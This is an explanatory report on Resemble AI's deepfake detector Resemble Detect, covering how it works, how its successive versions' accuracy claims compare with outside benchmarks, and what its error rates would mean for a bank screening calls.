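# Resemble Detect: Resemble AI's deepfake audio detector, its accuracy claims and its use

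## What Resemble Detect is and how it works

Resemble Detect is a commercial service from Resemble AI that estimates whether a machine made or altered a piece of audio, an image or a video. A customer submits a file or a live stream and receives a score, a label of real or fake, and a breakdown of which parts scored high. The service began in 2023 with audio only. Resemble AI has since replaced the underlying model several times, and has sold the current version, DETECT-World, since August 2026.

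Resemble AI also sells the kind of material that its detector looks for. Its first business was voice cloning, which produces synthetic speech (speech a machine makes from text or by converting one voice into another) that sounds like a particular person, often from a few seconds of recording. Zohaib Ahmed, the chief executive, dates the founding to 2019 in *Written Testimony of Zohaib Ahmed, CEO and Founder of Resemble AI* (2024), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee. The technology news site SiliconANGLE, in *Resemble AI hauls in $13M for its different approach to deepfake detection* (2025), gives 2018 and describes a later pivot to security. "Pivot" overstates the change, because the company released the detector together with a new voice converter, according to Speech Technology's *Resemble AI Launches Detector, a Deepfake Identifier*, and still lists Chatterbox, its open-source voice-cloning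 model, beside the detection products. Ahmed presents the combination as an advantage, since a detector needs large amounts of synthetic training data, which someone has to generate.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is a classifier that scores how likely a recording is to be synthetic. Resemble AI's scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 at the fake end. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector labels a recording fake, and any choice brings two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real recordings labelled fake. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of fake recordings labelled real. Suppose a tester runs 100 real and 100 fake clips through a detector at three thresholds (the numbers are invented):

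| Threshold | Real clips labelled fake | Fake clips labelled real | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 3 | 12% | 3% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6% | 6% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 15 | 1% | 15% | 92% |

The two rates are equal in the middle row, at 6%. This is the equal error rate (EER), and lower is better. The EER is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the choice of threshold, but a customer may have good reasons to use a different threshold from the one where the rates are equal. Accuracy, the share of all clips labelled correctly, hardly changes between the rows, although the difference between flagging 1 genuine caller in 100 and flagging 12 would matter to a bank.

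Error rates can be just as uneven in real tests. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of Resemble's detector was 98.3% accurate on 5,120 real and 5,120 fake clips. The detector labelled about 97% of the real clips and 99.5% of the fake ones correctly, so its FPR was about 3% (roughly 150 real clips wrongly flagged) and its FNR was about 0.5% (roughly two dozen fakes missed).

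An EER also depends as much on the test set as on the detector. *Fake-Mamba* (2025), an openly published detector built much like Resemble's, has an EER of 0.97% on one test from the academic ASVspoof challenges and 5.85% on In-The-Wild, a set of recordings from outside the laboratory.

There is a principled way to set the threshold. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, express the evidence as a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the measured features are if the recording is fake than if it is real. The rule is to label a recording fake when

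log(likelihood ratio) > log(cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative) + log(share of real recordings ÷ share of fake ones).

If missing a fake is as harmful as raising a false alarm, and one recording in a hundred is fake, the evidence has to favour "fake" by more than 99 to 1 to justify flagging a recording. If missing a fake is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 9.9 to 1. To turn a score between 0 and 1 into such a ratio, the developer has to calibrate it on recordings that resemble the ones the customer will submit. If the match is poor, the ratios are unreliable.

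### From waveform to verdict

Resemble AI has described DETECT-2B, the 2024 version, more fully than its other audio models, and the later ones build on it. DETECT-2B first converts a clip to a consistent format and divides it into short slices, or frames. Raw audio is a long list of air-pressure readings, so a speech encoder then turns the frames into lists of numbers (features) that describe the sound more usefully.

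Resemble names Wav2Vec2 as the encoder. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how such an encoder learns. During training, developers hide part of a recording, and the model has to pick the correct representation of the hidden part from a set that also contains wrong ones. This requires no transcripts or real/fake labels, so developers can use enormous amounts of ordinary speech. XLS-R, a variant common in academic detectors, covers 128 languages, but Resemble does not specify which variant it uses.

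An encoder trained this way captures a lot of information about speech but isn't trained specifically to detect fakes. For DETECT-2B, Resemble kept the encoder's weights frozen and inserted small trainable modules, called adapters, into its key layers. Training adjusts the adapters so that the features better distinguish real from synthetic audio. This takes much less computation than retraining the whole encoder.

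The features then go to a classifier. Resemble uses Mamba, a type of state-space model, which reads the frames in order while keeping a running summary called the state. The recurrence in *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) comes down to this:

new state = *a* × old state + a term computed from the current frame.

The model computes a new value of *a*, between 0 and 1, from each input. When *a* is near 1, the model keeps its summary of the earlier input, and when *a* is near 0, it discards most of it. This lets a detector relate an oddity in one frame to something several seconds earlier. A transformer, the more usual choice, compares every frame with every other, whereas the computation in *Mamba* (2023) grows only in proportion to the length of the recording, which helps with long calls.

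In the published design, this component updates its state by a fixed calculation, so the same input always produces the same state. Mamba differs from older state-space models in that the input controls how much the model retains. Resemble describes the component as "stochastic", moving between states by probability, which does not fit that design. VentureBeat repeated the description in its report on DETECT-2B.

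DETECT-2B contains several such sub-models, and their fused output is a score for each slice. These scores must then be combined into one score for the clip, a step called pooling. The choice of method matters because a plain average can hide a short stretch of cloned speech. If a one-minute call contains six seconds of cloned speech, and the genuine slices score 0.05 and the cloned ones 0.95, the average is 0.14, which would suggest a real recording even though the slice scores clearly show the cloned section. Resemble AI presented the first Detect in 2023 with a clip that also mixed real and synthetic speech. A voice actor speaks for five seconds before a synthetic copy takes over, and the score rises at about the sixth second.

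It is unclear how Resemble Detect combines its chunk scores into one. *Get Detection Result*, a page of Resemble AI's developer documentation, shows a sample response with chunk scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and an aggregated score of 0.566, well below the chunks' average of 0.8. The page gives no formula, and the figures may be placeholders. A customer who expects partly faked recordings should read the chunk scores as well as the label. Finally, Detect compares the aggregated score with a threshold, which Resemble AI lets DETECT-2B customers adjust.

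### What the detector can pick up

Generators, the models that produce synthetic speech, leave traces in the audio. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) sorts these traces into three levels. Across the whole signal, the frequency spectrum may be too smooth, or the background in silences may be wrong. In single speech sounds, generators handle vowels well but have trouble with the hiss of an "s", the burst of a "t" and the resonance of an "m". Over whole phrases, the traces appear in pitch, breathing and pauses. Negroni and colleagues isolated five traces (inconsistent pitch, over-smoothed spectra, degraded phase, uneven energy and spurious tones) by damaging real speech one way at a time and training a separate small model to recognise each kind of damage.

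Different generators leave different traces. In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, a 2026 paper from the detection company UncovAI, Singh, Nair and colleagues describe one generator that assembles speech from discrete audio codes and leaves rounding errors, and another that leaves faint periodic patterns at high frequencies.

A detector trained only on examples of real and fake audio will use whichever trace separates them most easily, and that trace may have little to do with speech. Cuccovillo and colleagues argue that most trained detectors respond to the vocoder, the final stage of a generator, which turns acoustic features into a waveform. Earlier studies they review found detectors relying on silences, background noise, and very high and very low frequencies. But a genuine recording picks up traces similar to a vocoder's when it passes through a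 neural codec, a newer kind of audio compression. When they compressed the real clips of a standard test set with neural codecs, recent detectors with Wav2Vec2-type encoders did markedly worse with all but one of them. Resemble's model was not in that comparison, but it belongs to the same family of detectors, so a buyer has reason to ask how it handles such recordings.

None of these traces depends on the meaning of the words, so a detector does not need to transcribe or understand them. Müller and colleagues tested this for DETECT-3B Omni, the 2025 version. They wrote 640 sentences, half ordinary business talk and half fraud scripts, and had eight people record each one. They then produced matching fakes with eight open-source voice-cloning models, two of them Resemble's own. Accuracy was 98.2% on the business sentences and 98.3% on the fraudulent ones. The 99% confidence interval for the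 difference was well within the margin they had set of two percentage points.

Three of the four authors work for Resemble and the fourth for Deutsche Telekom, a customer, but the design is reasonable for this narrow question. The study covers only native speakers of US English, as Resemble AI acknowledges. It does not show that the detector ignores speech sounds, and Chhibber and colleagues found that some sounds give a fake away much more readily than others. Accuracy was 97.9% for men and 98.7% for women, a gap that is within the margin but, based on the study's own confidence interval, too large to put down to chance.

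### The versions, 2023 to 2026

Resemble launched the original Detect in July 2023, claiming up to 98% accuracy. It learned its own version of a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment, and a neural network then produced the score. In December 2023 the company added the Deepfake Detection Dashboard, a web tool for checking audio, which the trade site Voicebot covered in *Resemble AI Releases New Real-Time Deepfake Audio Detector* (2023).

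DETECT-2B followed on 28 June 2024, with the encoder, adapters and Mamba classifier described above. The "2B" stands for two billion parameters. In *DETECT-2B* (2024), Ahmed claimed more than 94% accuracy in more than 30 languages and a result within 200 milliseconds.

Resemble AI next added image and video detection. According to its press release of 30 October 2024, it was already selling both under the name Resemble Detect Multimodal (Resemble AI, 2024). The company now calls DETECT-3B Omni its first multimodal step, but that product came out later, on 8 December 2025, with a claimed accuracy of 98%.

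On its product page, *DETECT-3B Omni*, Resemble AI explains that the system has separate audio and vision components and that the service routes each file to the appropriate one. The company markets them as one unified model with three billion parameters, but that figure is their combined total, so only some of the parameters are used on an audio file. The audio component extends DETECT-2B with more training data, better handling of telephone compression and a defence against replay attacks, in which someone plays a fake through a loudspeaker and re-records it to mask the digital traces.

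Resemble AI revealed more about its engineering in two smaller updates in summer 2026 than in its launches. On 22 June it deployed a new audio model. Its *Audio DFD model update* (2026) lists the model as Wav2Vec2 with Mamba, LoRA (a common adapter method) and LayerNorm (a standard way of keeping a network's internal values in range), with an EER of 4%. On 1 July the company rebuilt the video model on V-JEPA 2, according to its *Visual DFD model update* (2026). On 12 August it announced DETECT-World, claiming 99.47% accuracy for audio.

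### DETECT-World

V-JEPA 2 is a video model from Meta, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Like Wav2Vec2, it learns by predicting masked parts of its input, in this case regions of a video. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that it predicts an abstract representation of the missing region rather than its pixels. This favours the predictable aspects of a scene, such as persistent objects and continuing motion.

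*Introducing DETECT-World* (TB, Meade and colleagues, 2026) describes how Resemble turned this into a detector. The company retrained the whole network on real and manipulated material from hundreds of sources. The model processes video in four-second windows at 40 frames per second, and treats a still image as a motionless video. It divides each window into small patches of space and time and scores every patch. It uses these scores to produce an overall probability of manipulation, a frame-by-frame timeline of scores, and a heatmap of where the suspicious patches are in the picture. For videos longer than 60 seconds, the service switches off the heatmap and lowers the resolution, so the company advises resubmitting flagged passages as shorter clips.

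The written explanations that accompany a result come from a separate product, Resemble Intelligence, which uses Google's Gemini. Ahmed told SiliconANGLE that Gemini is not the detector.

Resemble calls the system a "world model" because, it says, the system checks whether a scene is physically possible, for instance whether shadows match the light, and can therefore catch fakes from generators it hasn't encountered before. The claim has a plausible basis, since V-JEPA 2 did learn from real footage how scenes change. But Resemble then trained the network on a large collection of known fakes, which also teaches it the ordinary traces of known generators. The announcement includes no experiment that separates the two effects, so it is unknown how much the system relies on anything like physics.

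Resemble AI states on its product page that DETECT-World checks every piece of content for both generator traces and physical consistency. The company's examples of physical consistency are all visual (lighting, motion, and the behaviour of objects and materials), and it does not explain what this check would examine in a phone call. TB and colleagues report that the audio part covers 54 languages, handles internet calls with data loss better than its predecessor, and responds in 399 milliseconds, down from 1,164. They do not name its encoder or classifier, or give its size. The last audio design the company disclosed was the Wav2Vec2 and Mamba model of June 2026, and DETECT-World probably uses that model or a close descendant for audio.

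## Checking the accuracy claims against outside tests

Resemble AI has published four main accuracy figures for audio: up to 98% in 2023, about 94% for DETECT-2B in 2024, 98.05% for DETECT-3B Omni and 99.47% for DETECT-World. The figures come from different tests and only the last two are comparable, so they don't show that accuracy fell and then recovered. To judge an accuracy figure, a buyer needs to know which model it describes, which recordings the tester used, who set the threshold, who ran the detector, and what has happened since.

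### From 98% to 99.47%

It is unclear which recordings produced the 2023 figure, and Ahmed repeated it to the Senate in April 2024 without describing a test. The figure is also a best case, since it was stated as "up to". According to *Resemble AI Releases New Real-Time Deepfake Audio Detector*, Ahmed said accuracy fell to 87% when the voice or track was new to the detector. That means 13 errors per hundred clips instead of two, and most of a bank's callers will be new to the detector.

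Resemble also ran the DETECT-2B test itself, but on harder material. Resemble AI's *Deepfake detection model* describes a test set of speakers, generation methods and languages that were absent from training. VentureBeat's *Resemble AI's next generation AI audio detection model Detect-2B is 94% accurate* reports a company result of at least 93% in each of six languages. The 94% figure should therefore probably be compared with the 87% from 2023, so the apparent decline may have been an improvement.

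DETECT-3B Omni has two accuracy figures that happen to agree but cover different languages. At launch, the company claimed 98% across 38 languages, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The second figure, 98.05%, came five months later from an English-only benchmark run by Podonos, a start-up that evaluates voice AI. DETECT-World scored 99.47% on the same benchmark.

When TB and colleagues announced DETECT-World, they charted the audio accuracy of all three generations and credited the numbers to Podonos. But DETECT-2B does not appear in the Podonos tables for May, June or October 2026, and Resemble was already advertising the 94% figure nearly two years before Podonos published its first results. Readers can rely only on the last improvement in the chart, a drop from 88 errors to 24 on the same recordings.

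### The Podonos benchmark

Podonos tests detectors on 4,524 English clips, half real and half synthetic, averaging 4.8 seconds. The project's code repository, *Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, lists the public collections VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS as the sources of the real speech. The synthetic speech comes from about 25 generators, including ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Resemble's own Chatterbox. Podonos ran each synthetic clip through a speech recogniser and discarded those whose transcripts did not match the script, then converted the whole set into six file formats. It publishes the recordings but not the labels showing which are real.

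Podonos runs every detector at its vendor's default threshold. It leaves out the equal error rate (EER) because finding the equal-error threshold requires knowing which clips are fake. This is closer to what a customer experiences, but a badly chosen default can make a reasonable model score poorly. Reality Defender's product flagged 53.7% of real clips as fake and missed only 3.6% of fakes, a pattern that a higher threshold might partly correct.

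The fullest account of the benchmark comes from a competitor. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, reproduced the release of 29 October 2026, in which their own company leads. These are some of the commercial results:

| Rank of 28 | System | Accuracy | FPR | FNR | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Neural Defend ARCAS (two models) | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3 each |
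| 3 | deetech.ai | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 20 |
| 4 | Resemble DETECT-World | 99.47% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 24 |
| 5 | Hiya | 99.14% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 38 |
| 9 | Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 98.05% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 88 |
| 13 | Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 224 |
| 17 | Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% | 745 |
| 18 | Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% | 1,076 |

Hiya declined 2.3% of the clips and Reality Defender declined 17.2%, and Podonos scored each on the rest. Both Resemble models accepted every clip. The published rates imply that DETECT-3B Omni flagged about 56 real clips as fake and missed about 32 fakes, while DETECT-World flagged 15 real clips and missed nine fakes.

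Podonos's own posts support most of this account. *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, from May 2026, has the same figures for DETECT-3B Omni. *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, from June, also has them and confirms that the clips and scoring had not changed. The titles of the later posts confirm that deetech.ai came first in September and Neural Defend in October. The evidence for DETECT-World's exact position in October is Neural Defend's table, although the 99.47% figure matches the one Resemble publishes.

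Resemble therefore led the first three releases, in May, June and August, and has not led since. The gap to deetech.ai is too small to mean much, because the 95% intervals that Selvarajan and colleagues calculated for the two error rates overlap heavily, at about 0.36% to 0.79% for DETECT-World and 0.29% to 0.68% for deetech.ai. Neural Defend's interval, 0.02% to 0.20%, overlaps with neither. On 23 November, Resemble AI's *Benchmarks for Deepfake Detection and Watermarking* (2026) still showed the August ranking with DETECT-World on top. The page carries the August date, but a buyer would not learn from it that two vendors had since overtaken Resemble.

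### Who ran the detectors

Selvarajan and colleagues explain that Podonos sent the clips to the public services of Resemble (for DETECT-3B Omni), Hive and Reality Defender. It later retired the software it used to do this, and vendors now run their own detectors and send Podonos a file of labels to score. DETECT-World's processing time in the October table is vendor-reported, so Resemble probably submitted the labels for that model itself.

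This weakens the result somewhat. When Podonos calls the public service, buyers know that the score is for the product on sale. A vendor that sends in a file could have used a special version of its model or corrected labels by hand, and no one could tell from the file alone. There is no sign that Resemble or anyone else did this. TB and colleagues describe the audio result as "externally validated", but that is fully true only of the scoring.

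Since October 2026, the rules have allowed each vendor one submission a month, with one model and one threshold. This limits how much a vendor can learn about the hidden answers by trial and error. But each vendor sees its result before deciding whether to publish it, so the table may be missing some poor results.

### How independent is the test?

Podonos has another connection with Resemble. It published a case study on how Resemble used its service to benchmark Chatterbox, and a second post, *Benchmarking Chatterbox Turbo*, on a later version. Neither company hid the relationship, and it is unclear whether Resemble paid for the work. The connection is a reason to want a second test, but it is weak evidence of bias because Podonos later published rankings that put Resemble behind two competitors.

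Including Chatterbox in the test set gives Resemble a small advantage, since it can train on as much Chatterbox output as it likes. Podonos does not publish the number of clips per generator, but if all 25 contributed equally, Chatterbox would account for about 90 of the 2,262 fakes. Even if DETECT-World caught all of them, removing them would raise its FNR only from 0.40% to 0.41%.

The real clips, which make up half of the test, are a bigger problem because they come from public collections. Although the labels are private, anyone could in principle search those collections for each clip, label the matches real and everything else fake, and score close to 100% without detecting anything.

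Even without any cheating, a detector trained on the same speech collections used in a test may learn to treat their recording conditions as a sign of real speech, and then raise more false alarms on real speech from other sources. Such reuse is common. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, an audit of 39 datasets, found substantial overlap in the sources of their real speech and warned that this can inflate claims of generalisation.

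DETECT-3B Omni's FPR was 2.5% on the Podonos clips and about 3% on the newly recorded speech that Müller and colleagues used, so any familiarity with the Podonos recordings does not seem to have lowered its FPR much. There is no such comparison for DETECT-World, whose 0.66% figure is more impressive.

### DFBench and Speech DF Arena

Resemble also ranks first on DFBench's *The Speech Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025*, with 96.7% accuracy (94.4% on real clips and 98.9% on fakes). The runner-up has 90.6%. The other systems in the top 20 appear to be research models rather than commercial products, so the ranking is of little use for comparing Resemble with Pindrop or Hiya.

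DFBench may not be a separate test from Podonos. Both have 4,524 files in the same six formats. In row after row of DFBench's results, the overall accuracy is the simple average of the accuracies on real and fake clips, which implies that DFBench, like Podonos, is half real and half fake. All three matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the two sites' sample submission lists give different formats for the same file numbers, and Resemble scored 96.7% on one test and 98.05% on the other. The sample lists may be only illustrative, and Resemble may have used different versions of its model.

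It is not known whether the two sets contain the same recordings, or who made them. The leaderboard lists no maintainer, and DFBench's account page lists no person or institution. DFBench published its speech set in September 2025, eight months before the first Podonos results. If the sets are the same, the two first-place results count as only one piece of evidence, and vendors had those eight months to study the unlabelled files. Podonos or DFBench could resolve this by stating where the recordings came from.

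Speech DF Arena (2025), a leaderboard run by academic researchers, tests detectors more broadly, on 14 public datasets. It reports an average EER, which allows a different threshold for each dataset, and a pooled EER, which uses one threshold for all of them. The leaderboard ranks detectors by pooled EER, which better reflects the situation of a customer who has to pick one threshold for all incoming audio.

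On its product page for DETECT-3B Omni, Resemble AI claims first place on this leaderboard and an EER below 6%. That ranking is out of date. Modulate's *Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that on 19 August 2026, DETECT-3B Omni was second on pooled EER and third on average EER. Modulate, a competitor, had taken first place itself, with an average EER of 1.104%. It says the next-best system made about 1.9 times as many errors, so Resemble's third-place average EER would be 2.1% or more.

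The claim was probably true earlier. In February 2026 the leading entry on Speech DF Arena was a proprietary model listed at 3 billion parameters, the same size as DETECT-3B Omni. Its accuracies correspond to a pooled EER of about 2.1% and an average EER of about 2.6%. If that entry is Resemble's, as its size and date suggest, the detector did considerably better than "below 6%".

The Arena is broad, but its datasets are public, answers included, so a vendor can train on closely related material. Because of the overlap that Fraunhofer AISEC found, the 14 datasets amount to fewer than 14 independent tests. Modulate's August comparison also covers the older Resemble model, not DETECT-World, which was then a week old.

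### Accuracy across different speakers

Apart from the leaderboards, no journalist or academic group appears to have published a test that names Resemble Detect. The most detailed study is the company's own, from July 2026. Besides examining fraudulent sentences and gender, Müller and colleagues compared speakers under and over 40, and speakers from the eastern and western United States. The differences between these groups also stayed within the two-point margin.

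They do not state how many people took part. Eight speakers recorded each sentence, and the speakers came from 30 states, so there were presumably at least 30 of them. The total matters because the confidence intervals are calculated as if every clip were an independent observation. If one person's voice tends to trigger false alarms, it will do so across their clips, and a few such people could account for a difference between groups. If there were few speakers, the true uncertainty would be greater than the intervals suggest.

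The study also combines the two kinds of error in its accuracy figures. Accuracy was 98.7% for eastern speakers and 97.7% for western ones, which is within the two-point margin. Each speaker contributed equal numbers of real and fake clips, so if the detector missed 0.5% of fakes in both groups, the FPR would be about 2.1% for eastern speakers and 4.1% for western ones. A genuine western caller would then be roughly twice as likely as an eastern one to be flagged as fake. This is only an illustration, since the actual split is unpublished. The study also claims that the detector recognises men's and women's real speech equally well, but gives no separate figures for real speech.

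Resemble AI's watermark might have made some of the fakes easier to catch. Two of the eight generators were versions of Chatterbox, and according to the company's *Chatterbox Turbo*, every output of that model carries PerTh, an inaudible signal that software can read. Müller and colleagues do not mention the watermark, and it is unclear whether the detector looks for it. But the effect can't have been large. The two models produced 1,280 of the 5,120 fakes, and the detector missed about 23 fakes overall. Even if the watermark let the detector catch every Chatterbox clip, so that all 23 misses were among the other 3,840 fakes, the detector still caught 99.4% of those.

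### An arithmetic check on images and video

Ahmed argued in *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results* (May 2026) that vendors' accuracy figures are hard to compare because each vendor controls its own test set and threshold. This fairly describes Resemble's image and video figures, which come from internal tests. The figures also contain an error that a reader can find without the data.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of fakes a detector catches, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of real items it passes. On any single test,

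accuracy = (share of fakes × TPR) + (share of real items × TNR).

Accuracy is thus a weighted average of the two rates and has to lie between them. The August 2026 table from TB and colleagues breaks this rule twice for the older model:

| DETECT-3B Omni | TPR | TNR | Stated accuracy | Accuracy if half the files were fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 93.40% | 97.64% | 86.70% | 95.5% |
| Video | 98.69% | 94.01% | 80.96% | 96.4% |

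The older model's accuracy figures probably come from a different test set than the rates beside them, or were averaged differently. DETECT-World's accuracy figures, 95.8% for images and 98.2% for video, are consistent with its rates, so the mismatch mainly affects the claimed improvement. The company advertises gains of 9.1 points on images and 17.2 on video. If the older model's rates are right and the test sets were balanced, the gains were about 0.3 and 1.9 points.

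Resemble AI later added that each of these tests used 1,000 files, but swapped the error rates. In the August table, DETECT-World wrongly flags about 2% of real videos and misses 0.95% of fake ones. The benchmarks page reverses these two figures.

The one outside figure for images comes from DFBench's *The Image Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025* (2025), which ranks Resemble first with 85.1%. Resemble correctly classified 94.7% of the real images but caught only 75.4% of the fakes, far below the 93.4% in the company's table. TB and colleagues attribute the first place to DETECT-3B Omni and say outside validation of DETECT-World on images and video is still in progress.

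## Using the detector in calls, meetings and browsers

The benchmarks test detectors on short, clean clips, one at a time. Customers are more likely to use Resemble Detect on live calls, in meetings or inside another product, and what they see depends on how they connect to it.

### Ways to use it

The most direct way to use the detector is through its programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a file or a link and gets back the label and scores described earlier. For audio labelled fake, Resemble AI can also name the generator that probably made it. A zero-retention mode deletes the file after analysis.

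Customers that can't send recordings elsewhere can install the detector on their own servers, including air-gapped ones, which have no outside connection. According to Resemble AI's *Start free. Detect deepfakes in real-time*, this version sends no usage data to the company.

For phone calls, the detector receives a live copy of the audio through SIP or SIPREC, two standards for internet calls. The call-centre product, Agent Assist, then shows the agent a yes-or-no flag without a score, so whoever sets the threshold for the flag largely decides which calls are treated as suspected deepfakes.

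A bot joins Zoom, Google Meet and Webex meetings as a named participant. On Microsoft Teams, the detector can run without a visible bot. The detector alerts the security team, and an administrator can set it to end the meeting automatically. Resemble AI added a voice check to the meeting detector in January 2026, according to its *Deepfake voice detection in Meetings* (2026).

Resemble AI has made conflicting statements about recording. In *Every call monitored for deepfakes in real time*, it promises that the service stores no call content. But its November announcements, collected in Releasebot's *Resemble Release Notes* (2026), say that the company keeps media for flagged participants. The company also suggests presenting the bot as a note taker, to fit existing consent policies. A customer's lawyers should review that suggestion, since attendees told only that the bot is a note taker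 would not know that software is analysing their faces and voices.

Resemble AI offers individuals a free Chrome extension, still in beta, that adds a scan button to media on web pages. It allows four free scans a day and labels media as authentic, AI-generated or uncertain. Its store listing, last updated in June 2026, showed 169 users. *Resemble AI launches deepfake detector & threat report* (Mitchell, 2026) also describes a bot for checking posts on X. The company has a free web detector too, although its pages are inconsistent about whether checking your own file requires an account. Since 24 November, Microsoft 365 Copilot users have been able to install a plugin that checks files of up to 10 MB.

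Checking audio costs $0.035 a second on the pay-as-you-go plan and $0.015 on the $350 and $1,000 monthly plans, according to Resemble AI's *Start free. Scale with your team*. A three-minute call costs $6.30 or $2.70, and 100,000 such calls would cost $270,000 at the lower rate. Checking only the first ten seconds of each call would cost $15,000, but would miss a cloned voice that comes in later. The company advertises discounts of up to 80% for large customers and prices on-premises installations individually.

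### Who is known to use it

Resemble AI lists Netflix, Paramount, Deutsche Telekom, the World Bank and Axel Springer among its customers. The list covers the whole company, which also sells synthetic voices, so a firm on it may not use Detect. For example, the company highlights on its site its AI narration for the Netflix series *The Andy Warhol Diaries*, which was voice generation.

Deutsche Telekom is the best-documented case. Resemble AI's *Telecom voice fraud detection at the network layer* describes the detector as "in production with Deutsche Telekom". Deutsche Telekom (2025) confirms only that Resemble won a prize in its T Challenge competition and that finalists would keep working with the company. For a trade fair in 2026, Resemble AI described the two firms as "now collaborating" to bring detection to phone networks, which sounds like an unfinished project. The relationship is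 clearly real, and a Deutsche Telekom employee co-wrote Resemble's study of speakers and content. But Deutsche Telekom does not appear to have confirmed production use, and there are no public figures for call volumes or errors.

*Could you tell your grandson's voice from a clone of it?* (Niknamian, 2026) seems to be the only published case study that clearly names Detect. It describes HughKnew, a tool that trains older people to recognise voice scams. Three people built it in a weekend at a hackathon that Resemble co-sponsored.

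There is even less evidence of use in the public sector. Resemble says that agencies in the United States, Canada and the European Union are customers, but names none. Resemble AI's *Know what's real with multimodal deepfake detection* advertises that the product is available through Carahsoft, a reseller to US government bodies. This doesn't show that any agency has bought it, and no named government contract for Detect seems to be public.

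On 19 November 2026, Microsoft named Resemble a certified deepfake detection partner for Teams. Resemble says certification lets a provider send its alerts into a meeting. It doesn't mention an accuracy test, so buyers shouldn't treat the certification as evidence that the detector is accurate.

### What the error rates mean for 100,000 calls

Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are synthetic. At the two models' error rates on the Podonos benchmark, the results would be:

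| | DETECT-3B Omni | DETECT-World |
|---|---|---|
| FPR and FNR | 2.5% and 1.4% | 0.66% and 0.40% |
| Synthetic calls caught, of 100 | about 99 | nearly all |
| Genuine callers flagged, of 99,900 | about 2,500 | about 660 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 4% | about 13% |

Both models catch almost every synthetic caller, but most of their alarms are false. Genuine callers outnumber synthetic ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the genuine callers produces more false alarms than correct ones. DETECT-World is a large improvement for the bank's staff, but it still flags six or seven genuine callers for every synthetic one.

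One synthetic call in a thousand may be too high an estimate. *Global Bank achieves real-time detection of deepfake voice fraud in contact centers*, a case study by the competitor Reality Defender, reports about 960 synthetic calls among 1.7 million, or roughly 1 in 1,800. At that rate, only about 8% of DETECT-World's alarms would be correct. The bank's figure depends on the detector's own errors, and results in deployment can differ widely from those in a benchmark. Reality Defender's product flagged more than half of the real clips in the Podonos test, but less than 0.06% of this bank's calls.

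In the table, each call also counts as a single clip. The Podonos clips average 4.8 seconds, and a three-minute call contains about 37 stretches of that length. If the detector checked each stretch separately and its errors were independent, a genuine call would have about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm, rather than 0.66%. Errors within a call are probably not independent, because the voice and the line stay the same, so the true figure should be lower, though it also depends on how the service combines the scores. Resemble has not published a false-positive rate per call, so a buyer would need to ask for it.

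### Choosing a threshold and checking the alarms

The bank could raise the threshold to lower the FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, about half the alarms would be correct if the detector still caught nearly every fake. Neural Defend's ARCAS achieved roughly that on the Podonos clips, according to Selvarajan and colleagues. Resemble has not published how many more fakes DETECT-World would miss at that threshold, so the bank would have to measure this on its own calls. It would need many calls, because 10,000 genuine ones would produce only about ten false alarms at that rate.

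The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a missed fake costs the bank $5,000 on average and each alarm leads to a $5 check (both figures are invented). By the likelihood-ratio rule given earlier, with 999 genuine calls for every fake, the bank should check any call where the evidence favours "fake" at all. If an alarm instead blocks the caller, and wrongly blocking a customer costs $100, the bank should block only when the evidence favours "fake" by at least about 20 to 1. A bank could sensibly use both thresholds, a low one for extra checks and a high one for stopping a transaction.

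A high score on its own can mislead. TB and colleagues describe DETECT-World's output as a calibrated probability, but don't give the share of fakes in the data they calibrated it on. If half of that data was fake, a score of 0.9 would mean a 90% chance that a recording from it was fake. If only one call in a thousand is fake, a call with the same score would have less than a 1% chance of being fake.

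Resemble AI warns that a score is not proof of manipulation. For important decisions, it recommends that customers tune the threshold to their own material and have people review uncertain scores. That may not be enough for a bank, because some false alarms will probably have high scores too.

Listening to the call again is a weak check. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Müller and Choong in which listeners recognised synthetic speech only about 69% of the time. A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but two detectors trained on similar data may well fail on the same voices and phone lines. Calling the customer back on a trusted number is a better check because it doesn't depend on the audio, and Reality Defender's *Financial Services* recommends pausing to do this before approving a change. If each callback takes five minutes, DETECT-World's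 roughly 760 alarms would take about 63 hours of staff time, compared with about 216 hours for DETECT-3B Omni's.

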